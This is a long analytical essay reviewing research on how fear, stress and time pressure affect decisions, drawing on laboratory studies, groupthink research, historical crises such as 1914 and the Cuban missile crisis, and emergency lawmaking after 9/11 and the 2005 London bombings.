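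Anger is therefore a strong rival explanation for retaliation and mass deportation, but a weaker one for baggage searches and closed immigration hearings, which look more like precautions. Polls that find the public "worried" about terrorism can't show whether fear or anger led to these policies. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*, distinguish feeling anxious about a threat, which they associate with avoiding risk, from perceiving one, which they associate with support for action against outsiders. Most of this research also concerns citizens, and a president who feels neither fear nor anger may still order a strike because voters are angry.

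### How much stress is too much

Researchers who study leaders in crises more often write about stress. In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, the political scientist Alexander George (1986) defines it as the anxiety or fear people feel when they perceive a severe threat to something they value. He drew on earlier research that found an "inverted U" relation between stress and performance. More stress improves performance up to a point. Beyond that point, it impairs attention, makes thinking more rigid and makes people think less far ahead.

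The curve is popular because it is consistent with both sides' views, but George thought it had limited practical value. Its shape differs between people and changes when they work in a group. The turning point varies with the task, and even between one person's attempts at the same task. Unless researchers know the turning point beforehand, they can fit the curve to almost any result by saying that successful leaders were under moderate stress and unsuccessful ones under too much.

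George put more weight on how people cope. When President Truman heard that China had entered the Korean War, he impulsively blamed his Republican opponents before settling down to deal with the crisis. George argues that a defensive reaction like this can give people time to recover and think properly, but that a sudden crisis may not allow that time. If he is right, a leader's reaction in the first hours is a poor guide to how well they will decide after a few days.

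The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann had proposed a similar theory, that people search for information most carefully under moderate stress. The master's thesis *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) tested it on executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturers that had recently opened or expanded factories or planned to do so. Only one of four measures of careful search, the number of alternatives considered, peaked at moderate stress. Even that evidence was weak, since chance alone would produce so strong a pattern nearly 8% of the time. Two other measures rose steadily with stress, and the fourth was unrelated to it. No measure of decision quality peaked at moderate stress.

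Executives choosing a site for a factory may never be stressed enough for the stress to do harm, because they usually have months to decide and nobody's life is at risk. Important decisions could also cause both stress and careful work, without the stress improving anything. Still, critics of fear expect people under strain to search less carefully, and Tait found only a weak sign of that at ordinary levels of business stress, in one of four measures.

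Researchers can briefly produce sharper stress in the laboratory, typically by asking volunteers to hold a hand in near-freezing water, or to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. In *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) pooled 11 studies that offered choices such as €20 now or €40 in a month. They found no overall difference between stressed and unstressed people in how strongly they preferred the earlier payment, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

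A 2014 review concluded that stress makes people considerably more impatient. But most of its 16 studies did not create stress in a laboratory. Many used questionnaires about hardships in people's lives, and people facing hardship may have good reasons to take money now rather than wait for more.

Stress may harm judgement more when people have to work out the rules for themselves. In *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) put 28 male students under stress with icy water and singing on camera, while another 29 put a hand in warm water. In one task, the students operated an imaginary oxygen system on Mars. Nobody told them that one setting produced less oxygen at first but raised later output. The stressed students made fewer of the choices that paid off in the long run.

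Forbes and colleagues left out studies in which people had to learn the payoffs by trial and error, so both findings can be true if stress has little effect on patience but slows learning. Slower learning would be a serious handicap in a new kind of emergency, where officials have most to learn. However, a study of 57 students is only weak evidence that stress slows learning.

### Deciding against the clock

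Four decades of research on time pressure and risk have produced conflicting results. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 213 effects from 83 papers with 65,574 participants. Time pressure made people more willing to take risks in 38.5% of the effects and less willing in 61.5%.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments. Time pressure tends to make people more cautious when they read the odds than when they learn them through experience, and more cautious about losses than about gains. People also became more cautious under a vague time limit than under a clear one, which suggests that telling officials to hurry may affect them differently from giving them a specific deadline.

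Time pressure, like fear, can change how much risk people take, but that change isn't necessarily an error. In *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, Lin and Jia (2023) gave 38 students one, two or three seconds to choose between a small stake and one five times as large. The students chose the larger stake more often when they had only one second. Both stakes had a 50% chance of winning, so this didn't lose them money on average.

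Haste more clearly harms judgement when a question has a right answer. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) asked 109 final-year medical students and clinicians 16 clinical questions, such as whether a patient could start nicotine replacement therapy two days after a heart attack (the right answer was yes). Participants first answered from memory. They then answered the same questions using a search engine for medical papers, with three, six or nine minutes to search. After each question, they rated whether they had enough time.

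| | Correct from memory | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to search | 31% | 41% |
| More than enough time | 36% | 65% |

Searching raised accuracy by 10 percentage points when people felt hurried and by 29 when they did not. Hurried participants also changed more right answers to wrong ones. Because participants rated the time pressure themselves, they may have felt most hurried on the hardest questions, which would exaggerate the effect of pressure. But the groups differed by only 5 points when they answered from memory, so difficulty probably explains only part of the gap.

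The extra minutes helped because the participants could look up something they didn't know. Similarly, a government gains from waiting a month if tests or hearings can produce new information in that time. Waiting achieves little if no one will know any more at the end of the month.

Haste can also make people more sensitive to how a choice is presented. People tend to prefer a guaranteed result when the options are described in terms of lives saved, but a gamble when the same options are described in terms of lives lost. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, time pressure strengthened this tendency, and participants spent less time looking at the information. Whoever writes the briefing may therefore have unusual influence over a minister who has an hour to decide.

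### Experts who decide fast

Some people regularly make good decisions in seconds. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced American fire commanders about 156 decisions. In most cases the commanders had considered only one option at a time, although the researchers had expected them to compare a few under pressure.

Klein describes how this works in *Sources of Power* (1998). Commanders recognise a fire as a familiar type, and a standard response comes to mind. They imagine carrying it out. If they foresee no problem, they give the order. Otherwise they adjust the plan or consider the next one that occurs to them. They look for the first plan that will work rather than the best one. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

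In one case, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire had been in the basement. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but Klein thinks he had noticed that the fire did not match any pattern he knew.

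Interviews like these show how experts think, but not how often they are right. People remember the hunches that saved lives better than the ones that came to nothing. Klein therefore worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for studying errors in intuitive judgement, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two requirements for trusting intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had long practice with good feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both requirements, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not. Confidence is no guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure when they have no real skill.

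Chess meets both requirements about as well as any activity can. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) finds patterns in players' moves consistent with experts seeing good moves almost at once and sensing which positions need longer thought. Yet in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), professional players made poorer moves when they had less time left, even among moves they had thought about for equally long. They also made poorer moves in complex and uncertain positions.

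Political leaders have much less chance than chess players to develop reliable instincts about crises. Few of them face more than one or two wars or epidemics. Feedback comes late and is hard to interpret, because a successful response can make the threat look like a false alarm. A prime minister may have excellent instincts about how parliament will react, because they draw on thousands of votes and conversations. The prime minister has no such experience with a new virus or weapon, but instincts about them will feel just as convincing.

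### From students to officials

George warned against applying laboratory results directly to governments. Laboratory subjects are usually students, who are younger and less experienced than political leaders. They tend to work alone on fairly simple tasks, while a president has advisers and an organisation that can support or constrain a decision. These differences suggest officials will do better than students under pressure. But officials also carry far heavier responsibility and may go days with little sleep in a long crisis, which suggests the opposite.

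In the few direct comparisons, professionals did not appear to be immune to these effects. In the experiment with the medical search engine, a small group of 24 doctors and nurses showed much the same pattern as students. In a 2015 National Public Radio broadcast, Vedantam described experiments in which Lerner angered military and national security experts with a picture of the American journalist James Foley beside the fighter who was about to behead him. The experts' thinking became simpler, as civilians' thinking did when they were angry.

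Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, tested professionals on a task closer to their own work. According to the university's Wilder School, almost 700 emergency managers and security officials from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia took part in a simulated crisis in which a foreign government interfered in an election. In one version human hackers carried out the attack, in another AI assisted the hackers, and in a third an AI program directed the whole operation.

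Participants who faced the attack directed by AI were more hesitant, doubted their training and asked for more intelligence. The other two groups mostly acted as trained. Experience and education affected how people responded to AI-assisted hackers, but made no difference when AI directed the attack.

An unfamiliar and alarming attacker made people slower to act and keener to learn more, which is nearly the reverse of what critics of fear would predict. Whether this improved their decisions depends on the deadline. If the election is a month away, another intelligence report is probably worth having, but if the polls open tomorrow, hesitation could let the attack succeed.

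A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their whole profession behaved very differently, taking risks and acting rashly against the AI-directed attack. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem*, blames sweeping assumptions about technology. That is plausible, but Whyte could not assign beliefs at random, so people who expect AI to replace them may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as already being more reckless.

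Whyte found similar hesitation in two later simulations with military and policy professionals, which the VCU Wilder School also describes. Participants became less certain and asked for more intelligence when an AI system had the authority to make decisions, but not when it only gave advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a different result from crisis games in 2023, in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security faced a rival great power. What they knew about the rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. The results may differ because the CSIS players were judging how advanced a rival was, while Whyte's participants were dealing with an AI system that made the decisions.

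## How leaders decided in international crises

Political scientists can't randomly assign leaders to crises, so they use messages, minutes, tape recordings and memoirs to study how leaders decide under threat. The two cases they have studied most often are the summer of 1914, when Europe went from an assassination to a world war in little more than five weeks, and October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba but avoided it.

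### July 1914 and October 1962

Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, used content analysis to study the messages that European leaders exchanged as the crisis of 1914 deepened, sorting their statements into categories and counting them. He expected rising stress to make leaders think more about time, and more about the immediate future than the distant one, and the messages fitted both expectations. Leaders on both sides also tended to write as if they had almost no choice themselves, while the enemy was still free to stop.

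Vienna and Berlin chose the policy that led to war in 1914 well before the frantic last days of the crisis, when most of the pressure came. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary on 5 and 6 July, about a week after the assassination. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum on 23 July and began shelling Belgrade on the 29th. The crisis is therefore less clear a case of pressure distorting judgement than it looks, even though no government will stop if each believes that only its enemy can. Herwig argues in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* that decision-makers in all the major powers recognised the hazards and knew that their choices could widen the war.

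The political scientist Levy concluded that alliances, national interests and domestic problems had already made war likely by the time of the assassination. He thought leaders had limited room to manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on. If so, the leaders who said they had few options were partly right, and counting such statements can't show whether a leader was overlooking options or had few left.

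On Sunday 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy assembled his advisers on Tuesday 16 October. Intelligence specialists estimated that the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George, Hall and Simons, reports that one of Kennedy's first decisions was not to be hurried. At first almost everyone, including Kennedy, was drawn to an air strike, and accepting the missiles briefly seemed the only alternative. Kennedy tried not to influence his advisers and asked them for other ideas. On Wednesday the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, developed the idea of a naval blockade, and support for an air strike declined over the following days. Kennedy later said that if he had needed to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did".

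The advisers, who became known as ExComm, met in secret from 16 to 22 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. That week, they faced a grave threat without pressure from a frightened public.

The missile crisis is good evidence that haste can be harmful, but poor evidence that fear is. Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Kennedy's estimate that the chance of disaster was between one in three and even. Fear of nuclear war was a strong reason to look for a less dangerous option than bombing. George thinks this fear, which both sides shared, was the main reason no confrontation between the superpowers in the first 40 years of the Cold War led to fighting between their forces.

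The deliberations during the Cuban Missile Crisis were less impressive than their reputation. American universities long taught the crisis as "a shining example of crisis management", in the words of an essay quoted by the United States Institute of Peace. A blockade could keep new missiles out of Cuba but could not remove the ones already there, and when Kennedy announced it on 22 October, his advisers had not resolved how it would get them withdrawn. The available accounts hardly mention any discussion of whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could be made to retreat. *Rationality at the Brink* (1978) argues that Kennedy's reasoning suppressed the conflict between his two aims, avoiding war and avoiding humiliation. A more recent conference paper, *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that false assumptions about Khrushchev guided ExComm,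 Kennedy's group of advisers, throughout.

Luck also helped. Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. If the crisis had ended in war, historians would probably fault the same week of meetings for failing to ask obvious questions.

### Groupthink and the seven symptoms

The psychologist Irving Janis built a theory of group decision-making by comparing four American failures with two decisions he thought groups had made well. The failures were the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation of the war in Vietnam from 1964 to 1967. The successes were the Marshall Plan and the response to the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy was responsible for both the Bay of Pigs and the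 missile crisis decisions, made only 18 months apart and with many of the same advisers, which suggested to Janis that the way the group worked had made the difference.

Janis called the failing groupthink, a close group's tendency to put agreement ahead of examining its options. In *Group think*, an article for general readers, he explains that members of a close group dislike creating disunity, so they tend to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. They keep their doubts to themselves and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. Because nobody objects, each member assumes the others agree.

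*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lists the conditions that Janis thought produced groupthink. The group must be fairly close-knit. Groupthink is more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, if its leader promotes a favourite option, if it has no settled procedure or if its members are very alike. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when members face an outside threat and see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of research on the theory, Janis added outside threat to his list only after studying the Watergate cover-up.

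Groupthink, which critics of fear often cite, doesn't fit their argument well because one of its signs is an illusion of invulnerability. Members are so confident of success that they ignore warnings and make no plans for failure, which is almost the opposite of panic. Janis reconciled this confidence with stress by treating groupthink as a way of coping, in which people reassure one another instead of facing a painful choice. If he was right, a cabinet may seem cheerful even when it is under dangerous stress.

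Janis and a fellow psychologist, Leon Mann, also listed seven symptoms of defective decision-making, which researchers can look for in any decision. The invented examples below concern a cabinet considering an air strike on enemy missiles.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of alternatives | Ministers discuss bombing and doing nothing, but not a blockade. |
| Incomplete survey of objectives | They never settle whether they want to remove the missiles or the enemy's government. |
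| Failure to re-examine the preferred choice | Once they favour a strike, they stop asking how the enemy might retaliate. |
| Failure to re-examine rejected alternatives | They dismissed talks on Monday, and don't reconsider when the enemy offers concessions on Thursday. |
| Poor information search | Nobody asks the air force how many missiles a strike would miss. |
| Selective bias in processing information | They accept reports that favour a strike and look for faults in the others. |
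| Failure to develop contingency plans | They have no plan for what to do if the strike fails. |

Laboratory tests have given groupthink theory only partial support. Aldag and Fuller describe a 1977 experiment in which teams of students handled a simulated crisis over school staff. Teams whose leaders had learned to invite discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pressed their own view. Whether the members already knew one another made no difference, although Janis thought closeness was essential. In another experiment, a researcher told some groups that they had to cooperate and that time was short. Among these groups, those that expected to get on well disagreed less than those that did not, but this was the only significant result. Less disagreement could reflect groupthink or simply a focus on the task.

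### Scoring 19 crises

Herek and colleagues tested a later link in the theory, whether a poor decision process leads to a poor result. They studied 19 crises from 1947 to 1973, under five American presidents, and used published accounts to score each crisis for the seven symptoms. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and whether it had increased or reduced international conflict. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

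With nineteen cases, researchers can show that a relationship probably exists, but not how strong it is. If a study of that size found a correlation of 0.6, which is high for research on human behaviour, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 (weak) and 0.83 (very strong).

Herek and colleagues studied only how the decision process relates to outcomes, so even a strong relationship would not show that fear does harm. Critics of fear also have to show that it worsens the process. If fear affects outcomes only by making the process worse, its overall effect depends on both steps. For example, if fear had a correlation of 0.2 with symptoms of a poor process, and those symptoms had a correlation of 0.6 with bad outcomes, fear's correlation with bad outcomes would be only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

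A hard problem could also cause both the symptoms and the bad outcome, because a president with only terrible options has few alternatives worth surveying.

Two years later, Welch objected, citing new evidence about the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, suggesting that the sources Herek and colleagues had used for it were incomplete. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) defended their work in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Their reply concerned one crisis, and changing the score of one crisis in 19 will not usually overturn a strong correlation.

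The other 18 crises are a more serious worry, because if the histories of the best-documented crisis left out important facts, those of less famous crises probably left out more. If such mistakes were random, they would tend to hide a real relationship. But they can create a false one if they depend on the outcome, as they probably did in the early histories of the missile crisis. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, those histories portrayed a heroic president and his brother forcing the Soviets to back down. A reader scoring the decision from them would find few faults in it.

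Neither side in 1989 had most of the best evidence, Kennedy's secret tapes of ExComm's meetings. The Kennedy Library released more than 17 hours of the recordings, 77% of the total, in October 1996 and February 1997, according to the History News Network.

Welch's doubts about the criteria also have some merit. The seven symptoms describe departures from a thorough, deliberate procedure, which isn't always the best one. Gary Klein's fire commanders, who considered one option at a time, would have shown several symptoms on Janis and Mann's list, yet their quick decisions could be sound. The list probably suits political leaders better, because few of them have the fire commanders' kind of experience. Even so, it doesn't distinguish a careless omission from a sensible decision not to spend time on a hopeless option.

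Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, examined 30 teams facing impending crises in businesses and other organisations. Symptoms of defective decision-making did not significantly predict how well the teams performed. Signs of groupthink fell into two clusters, and teams with more of one cluster performed better. Confidence and unity may help a team that has to carry out its own decision, whereas a president's advisers mostly leave that to others.

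### Does stress lead to a poor process?

Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, returned to the same 19 crises to find out what came before the errors. Five conditions were associated with faulty decisions: leaders who were not impartial, a lack of methodical procedures, an inflated view of the group, closed minds and pressure to conform. Having very similar members was unrelated to faulty decisions, and so was a recent failure, which Janis had expected to make a group insecure and so more prone to groupthink.

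Closed-mindedness and selective use of information are nearly the same thing, so it's not surprising that they occur together. The findings about leaders and procedures are more useful, because a government can put both in place before a crisis begins.

Esser describes a 1992 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion by another method. They studied Janis's seven cases and three more, including Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany. For each case, they used historians' accounts to profile the group on a set of statements about how groups behave, then compared the profile with an ideal picture of groupthink. The search for agreement was strongly linked to faults in organisation and procedure, but only weakly to a stressful situation.

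In the 31 decisions that Schafer and Crichlow studied in 2002, features of the situation, including stress and time limits, mattered very little. By contrast, the group's structure and how it handled information were each related to both outcomes, national interests and the level of international conflict. If the main problem were that frightened or hurried leaders think badly, the most stressful and hurried cases should have had noticeably worse decision-making processes.

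With only 31 cases, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiments on fear and caution found an average correlation of 0.22. If stress had an effect of that size on presidents, a study this small would detect it only about one time in five. The findings are evidence against an effect of stress so large that organisation would hardly matter, but they are compatible with a small one.

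Schafer and Crichlow extended this work to 39 cases from nine administrations in their book *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*. Fulton (2010), a former American diplomat who reviewed the book, counts 37 possible influences on the outcome: 11 describe the outside situation, 11 the group's structure, 8 its procedures and 7 its leader's psychology. Only one of the 11 features of the situation, which included the level of threat and public opinion, was statistically significant. If none of the 11 had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 43% chance of at least one significant result. On Fulton's reading, distrust of other people's motives was the leader's trait most consistently associated with a poor decision-making process.

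Schafer and Crichlow devote one chapter to the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003, and describe the group behind it as "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". The administration had more than a year to think about Iraq and chose when to invade, so by Hermann's definition it was not in a crisis. Officials spoke of urgency, but no external deadline prevented a more careful process. They also fought among themselves, unlike the close, harmonious group that Janis described.

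In an older review, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) were much more negative about time pressure. Their report to the US Defense Department, *Crisis Management*, reduced more than a hundred studies to 81 propositions, and they judged which had good support. They concluded that people who feel short of time consider fewer alternatives, are more likely to choose the wrong one and often decide before they have to. They also found that established groups manage crises better than groups put together for the occasion, and that crises bring more information than people can absorb. They could not say at what point on the inverted-U curve stress begins to do more harm than good.

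Their standard was fairly lenient. A proposition needed only two sound studies and either some evidence from real decisions or an intuitive fit with them. ExComm was also an exception to their rule about established groups, because Kennedy assembled it in a hurry.

Both bodies of research could still be right. An experiment gives everyone the same task and resources, then cuts their time. A president short of time can put hundreds of people to work, cancel other business and sometimes gain time with an interim move such as a blockade. These efforts may offset much of the harm of pressure. Alternatively, historians' accounts may not be detailed enough to reveal the harm. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence of how well the same leaders decided as the pressure on them changed.

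### Israel in 1967 and 1973

Michael Brecher's research comes closest to providing that evidence. In *State Behavior in International Crisis* (1979), he followed one government through two crises and traced how its behaviour changed as stress rose and fell. He defined stress by leaders' perceptions of a threat to important values, time pressure and a likelihood of war. Unlike Hermann, he did not require surprise.

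The crises gave Israeli leaders very different amounts of time. In May 1967 Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. The cabinet debated for about two weeks and sent the foreign minister to Paris, London and Washington to find out what help Israel could expect. Israel attacked on 5 June. Early on 6 October 1973 the government learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The prime minister, Golda Meir, had a few hours to decide how to respond. She ordered a mobilisation and rejected a pre-emptive strike.

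Brecher tested 23 hypotheses from studies of 1914, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis against the two Israeli cases, and more than two-thirds held. They concerned how leaders process information, whom they consult, which bodies decide and how leaders consider alternatives. This suggests that the effects of stress are fairly regular across countries and decades, so a government could plan for them.

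However, effects that occur regularly in crises aren't necessarily harmful. If a prime minister consults different people as war approaches, the decision may lose useful criticism or gain useful expertise. The comparison between 1967 and 1973 also shows how much the search for information depends on the time available. The cabinet had time to send a minister abroad for answers in 1967, but not on the morning of 6 October 1973, no matter how calm its members were.

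Israel's most costly error in 1973 came before its leaders were under stress. Military intelligence had seen Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering but thought war unlikely until almost the last moment. A study that starts when leaders become alarmed will leave out mistakes like this one, which was caused by too little alarm.

Brecher also helped to found the International Crisis Behavior Project, which records the same facts about each of hundreds of crises around the world. In its data for 1918 to 2003, the stress on decision-makers is related to how governments handle a crisis and how it ends. The relationship is different for countries in a long-running conflict. A government that has faced the same enemy for decades is less likely to be surprised and more likely to have a plan, which may explain the difference.

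That analysis covered how quickly a government responded, how many people took part in the decision, what kind of response they chose, whether the crisis ended decisively and how tense relations were afterwards. None of these measures shows whether the leaders chose well. A quick response by a small group could be rash or could be what the situation required. Grave threats also tend to demand quick responses, so stress and speed would be correlated even if stress had no effect on judgement.

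### Few cases and known endings

The evidence on leaders rests on fewer independent cases than the number of publications suggests. The original study, Schafer and Crichlow's 1996 article, and *Explaining groupthink* (1999) all used the same 19 Cold War crises, so any peculiarity of those crises, or of the books about them, will affect all three. *Explaining groupthink* examined three of the presidents' personality traits and found that only conceptual complexity, the tendency to see an issue from several sides, was strongly linked to how they made decisions. Harry Truman scored low on it, yet he was president both for the Marshall Plan, which Janis classed as a success, and for the advance into North Korea, which he classed as a failure.

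Hindsight alone could produce a substantial correlation. Suppose the decision process has no effect on outcomes, half of all crises end badly, and the number of recorded symptoms typically varies by about 1.5 around its average. If historians' hindsight then adds 1.5 symptoms to the count for each crisis that ended badly, symptoms and bad outcomes will have a correlation of about 0.45. Herek and colleagues had different people rate the outcomes, but this does not remove a bias already in the history books.

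James Esser and a co-author sorted statements in the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and found twice as many that fitted groupthink as contradicted it. The proportion rose in the 24 hours before the launch and stayed high. But they acknowledged that they had no successful launches for comparison. Aldag and Fuller point out that people normally converge on an answer as they approach a decision, so the same pattern might appear before a launch that went well.

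Studies of crises also lack a comparison group of calm decisions. All 19 cases in the 1987 study were crises, so the presidents were probably under considerable stress in every one. Comparing these cases could show whether another factor predicted outcomes better than the level of stress did, but not whether the presidents would have decided better if they had been calm. Schafer and Crichlow's later cases varied more, and Brecher followed changes in stress within each crisis, but neither compared crises with a sample of routine decisions by the same leaders.

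Another weakness of the outcome ratings, which Schafer and Crichlow acknowledge, is that they measure success from one side's perspective, although the result also depends on the opponent. Kennedy's blockade worked because Khrushchev chose to withdraw the missiles, but the same decision could have ended in disaster if the Soviet leader had been more reckless.

A better test would give coders only the documents that officials had on the day they decided, with names and dates removed where possible. It would also mix crises with routine decisions by the same governments. Coders would recognise the Cuban missile crisis, but not most trade disputes or minor border incidents. If the hurried and frightening decisions still showed more symptoms of poor decision-making, hindsight would be a much less likely explanation.

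## Laws and rules made after attacks and accidents

Laws leave a fuller public record than private meetings, so researchers can compare what the executive asked for with what the legislature passed, and then track the powers it granted for decades afterward.

In *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, Vermeule (2008) used three laws to test the claim that frightened legislators give the executive whatever powers it wants. The US Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after them. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 followed the London bombings of 7 July 2005.

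| Law | What the executive asked for | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of force (2001) | Force against those behind the attacks, power to pre-empt any future "terrorism or aggression", and whatever money the president thought necessary | Force against those who carried out or aided the attacks, and those who harboured them |
| Patriot Act (2001) | Power to detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds without judicial review, and wider surveillance powers | Detention for seven days before charges or deportation proceedings, judicial review, and wider surveillance powers, many with an expiry date |
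| Terrorism Act 2006 | Detention of terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge, instead of 14, and a broad offence of glorifying terrorism | Detention for up to 28 days, and an offence limited to intentional or reckless glorification |

### Why legislators refused

In September 2001 congressional leaders were protecting Congress's power more than civil liberties. If the president could use force against any future "aggression", he might never have to ask Congress for permission again. Several members recalled the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which President Johnson had used to justify the war in Vietnam. Minutes before the vote, the White House asked to add the words "in the United States", which would have allowed military force at home, but Senate leaders refused.

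Haste can weaken a president's bargaining position, as it did with the Patriot Act. A House committee with a Republican majority would not take up the administration's draft, and the Republican leader in the House, Dick Armey, added expiry dates for the most disputed powers. When the White House negotiator objected, the Democratic Senate leader, Tom Daschle, asked whether the president would veto the bill, and the negotiator had to say no. Everyone in Washington was in a hurry that autumn, the president most of all. Vermeule explains the outcome with a standard result from bargaining theory, that the side that loses more from delay makes the larger concessions.

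In Britain, the prime minister, Tony Blair, refused to compromise on his proposal to let police hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge, and 49 Labour MPs voted against him. His home secretary could not point to a case in which the existing 14-day limit had clearly been too short and only 90 days would have been enough. David Winnick, the Labour MP who proposed 28 days, said he had doubled the existing limit because that seemed reasonable. One poll had found that 72% of the public favoured 90 days, although critics disputed its wording.

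These episodes seriously weaken the idea that legislatures give executives a blank cheque. But the size of the request is a poor standard for judging the result, because an executive can ask for far too much, get less, and still get too much. If 14 days was enough, then 28 was excessive, even though the vote was Blair's first defeat in the Commons. Vermeule recognises this problem and argues that the executives really wanted most of what they asked for. That strengthens his claim that they lost control of the process, but it doesn't show how much power they needed.

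A comparison with calmer lawmaking would help more, and Vermeule mentions one in a footnote. In 2006, with no new attack to respond to, the Bush administration got almost everything it proposed in the Military Commissions Act, which governed trials of suspected terrorists. Critics of emergency lawmaking would expect the opposite. Vermeule doesn't give the comparison much weight, because the administration may have asked for less.

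Limits in a statute also matter less if officials can use another power. While Congress was cutting indefinite detention to seven days, the government was holding foreigners under ordinary immigration law. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2003 that the government had detained 762 of them in the investigation of the September 11 attacks, and that the FBI took an average of 80 days to clear each one.

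### Twenty-five years of the authorisation of force

The authorisation of force has lasted much longer than most of its supporters can have expected. It has no end date or geographical limit, as Crisis Group, an organisation that studies armed conflict, points out. Many members of Congress thought they were approving force only against people with a real connection to the attacks, according to Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*. (AUMF is the usual abbreviation for an authorisation for use of military force.)

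Presidents extended the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force by interpretation. The reasoning, as described by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, is that the law covers al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks, and therefore, under the law of war, also covers its "associated forces". These are organised armed groups that have joined al-Qaeda in fighting the United States. The government then applied the law to the Islamic State, whose predecessor had been al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, although the two had become enemies by 2014. The law professor Carlissa Carson told The Washington Times (2025) that the Islamic State did not exist in 2001.

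By late 2021, presidents had cited the law for counterterrorism operations in 22 countries (Savell, 2021, *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*). An official report to Congress, the *Annual 1264 Report on Legal and Policy Framework*, lists six countries where the American military used force in 2019 alone: Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya.

Congress often knew little about these operations. In 2001 it voted down a requirement for regular reports and relied on an older law, the War Powers Resolution, as a Congressional Research Service memo explains. Savell found that presidents described operations vaguely and left some out. They cited the authorisation for Niger only after an ambush there killed four American soldiers in 2017. A December 2019 law required a report every 180 days, but the Trump administration never filed one, according to Crisis Group.

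This history weakens Vermeule's account of the law. Congress refused to authorise a general war on terrorism, but presidents still got much of what it had refused. In 2006 the administration argued that the authorisation allowed it to monitor some communications inside the United States without a warrant, although Daschle had already objected that the Senate had expressly refused to extend the law to American soil. The narrower wording still had some effect. When an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, the government relied on the president's constitutional powers and the 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq, because nobody could easily tie Iran's army to the attacks of 2001.

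Haste may not explain why the law has lasted, because war authorisations seem to last a long time however carefully Congress considers them. Congress debated the Gulf War for months before authorising it in January 1991. The war ended within weeks, but the authorisation stayed in force until December 2025, when Congress repealed it together with the one from 2002.

One reason is that a repeal is itself a law, which the president can veto. Congress can grant a power by simple majority but needs two-thirds of both houses to remove it if the president objects. Posner and Vermeule had complained that the ratchet thesis lacked a mechanism, and the veto is a fairly good one. Congress can also attach conditions to funding, which, according to testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), forced presidents to change missions in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993. Vladeck (2024)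 complains in *Bonus 99 Justice Breyer and the AUMF* that Congress has mostly acquiesced on the AUMF, leaving its original text unchanged while presidents of both parties applied it to groups ever more distant from al-Qaeda.

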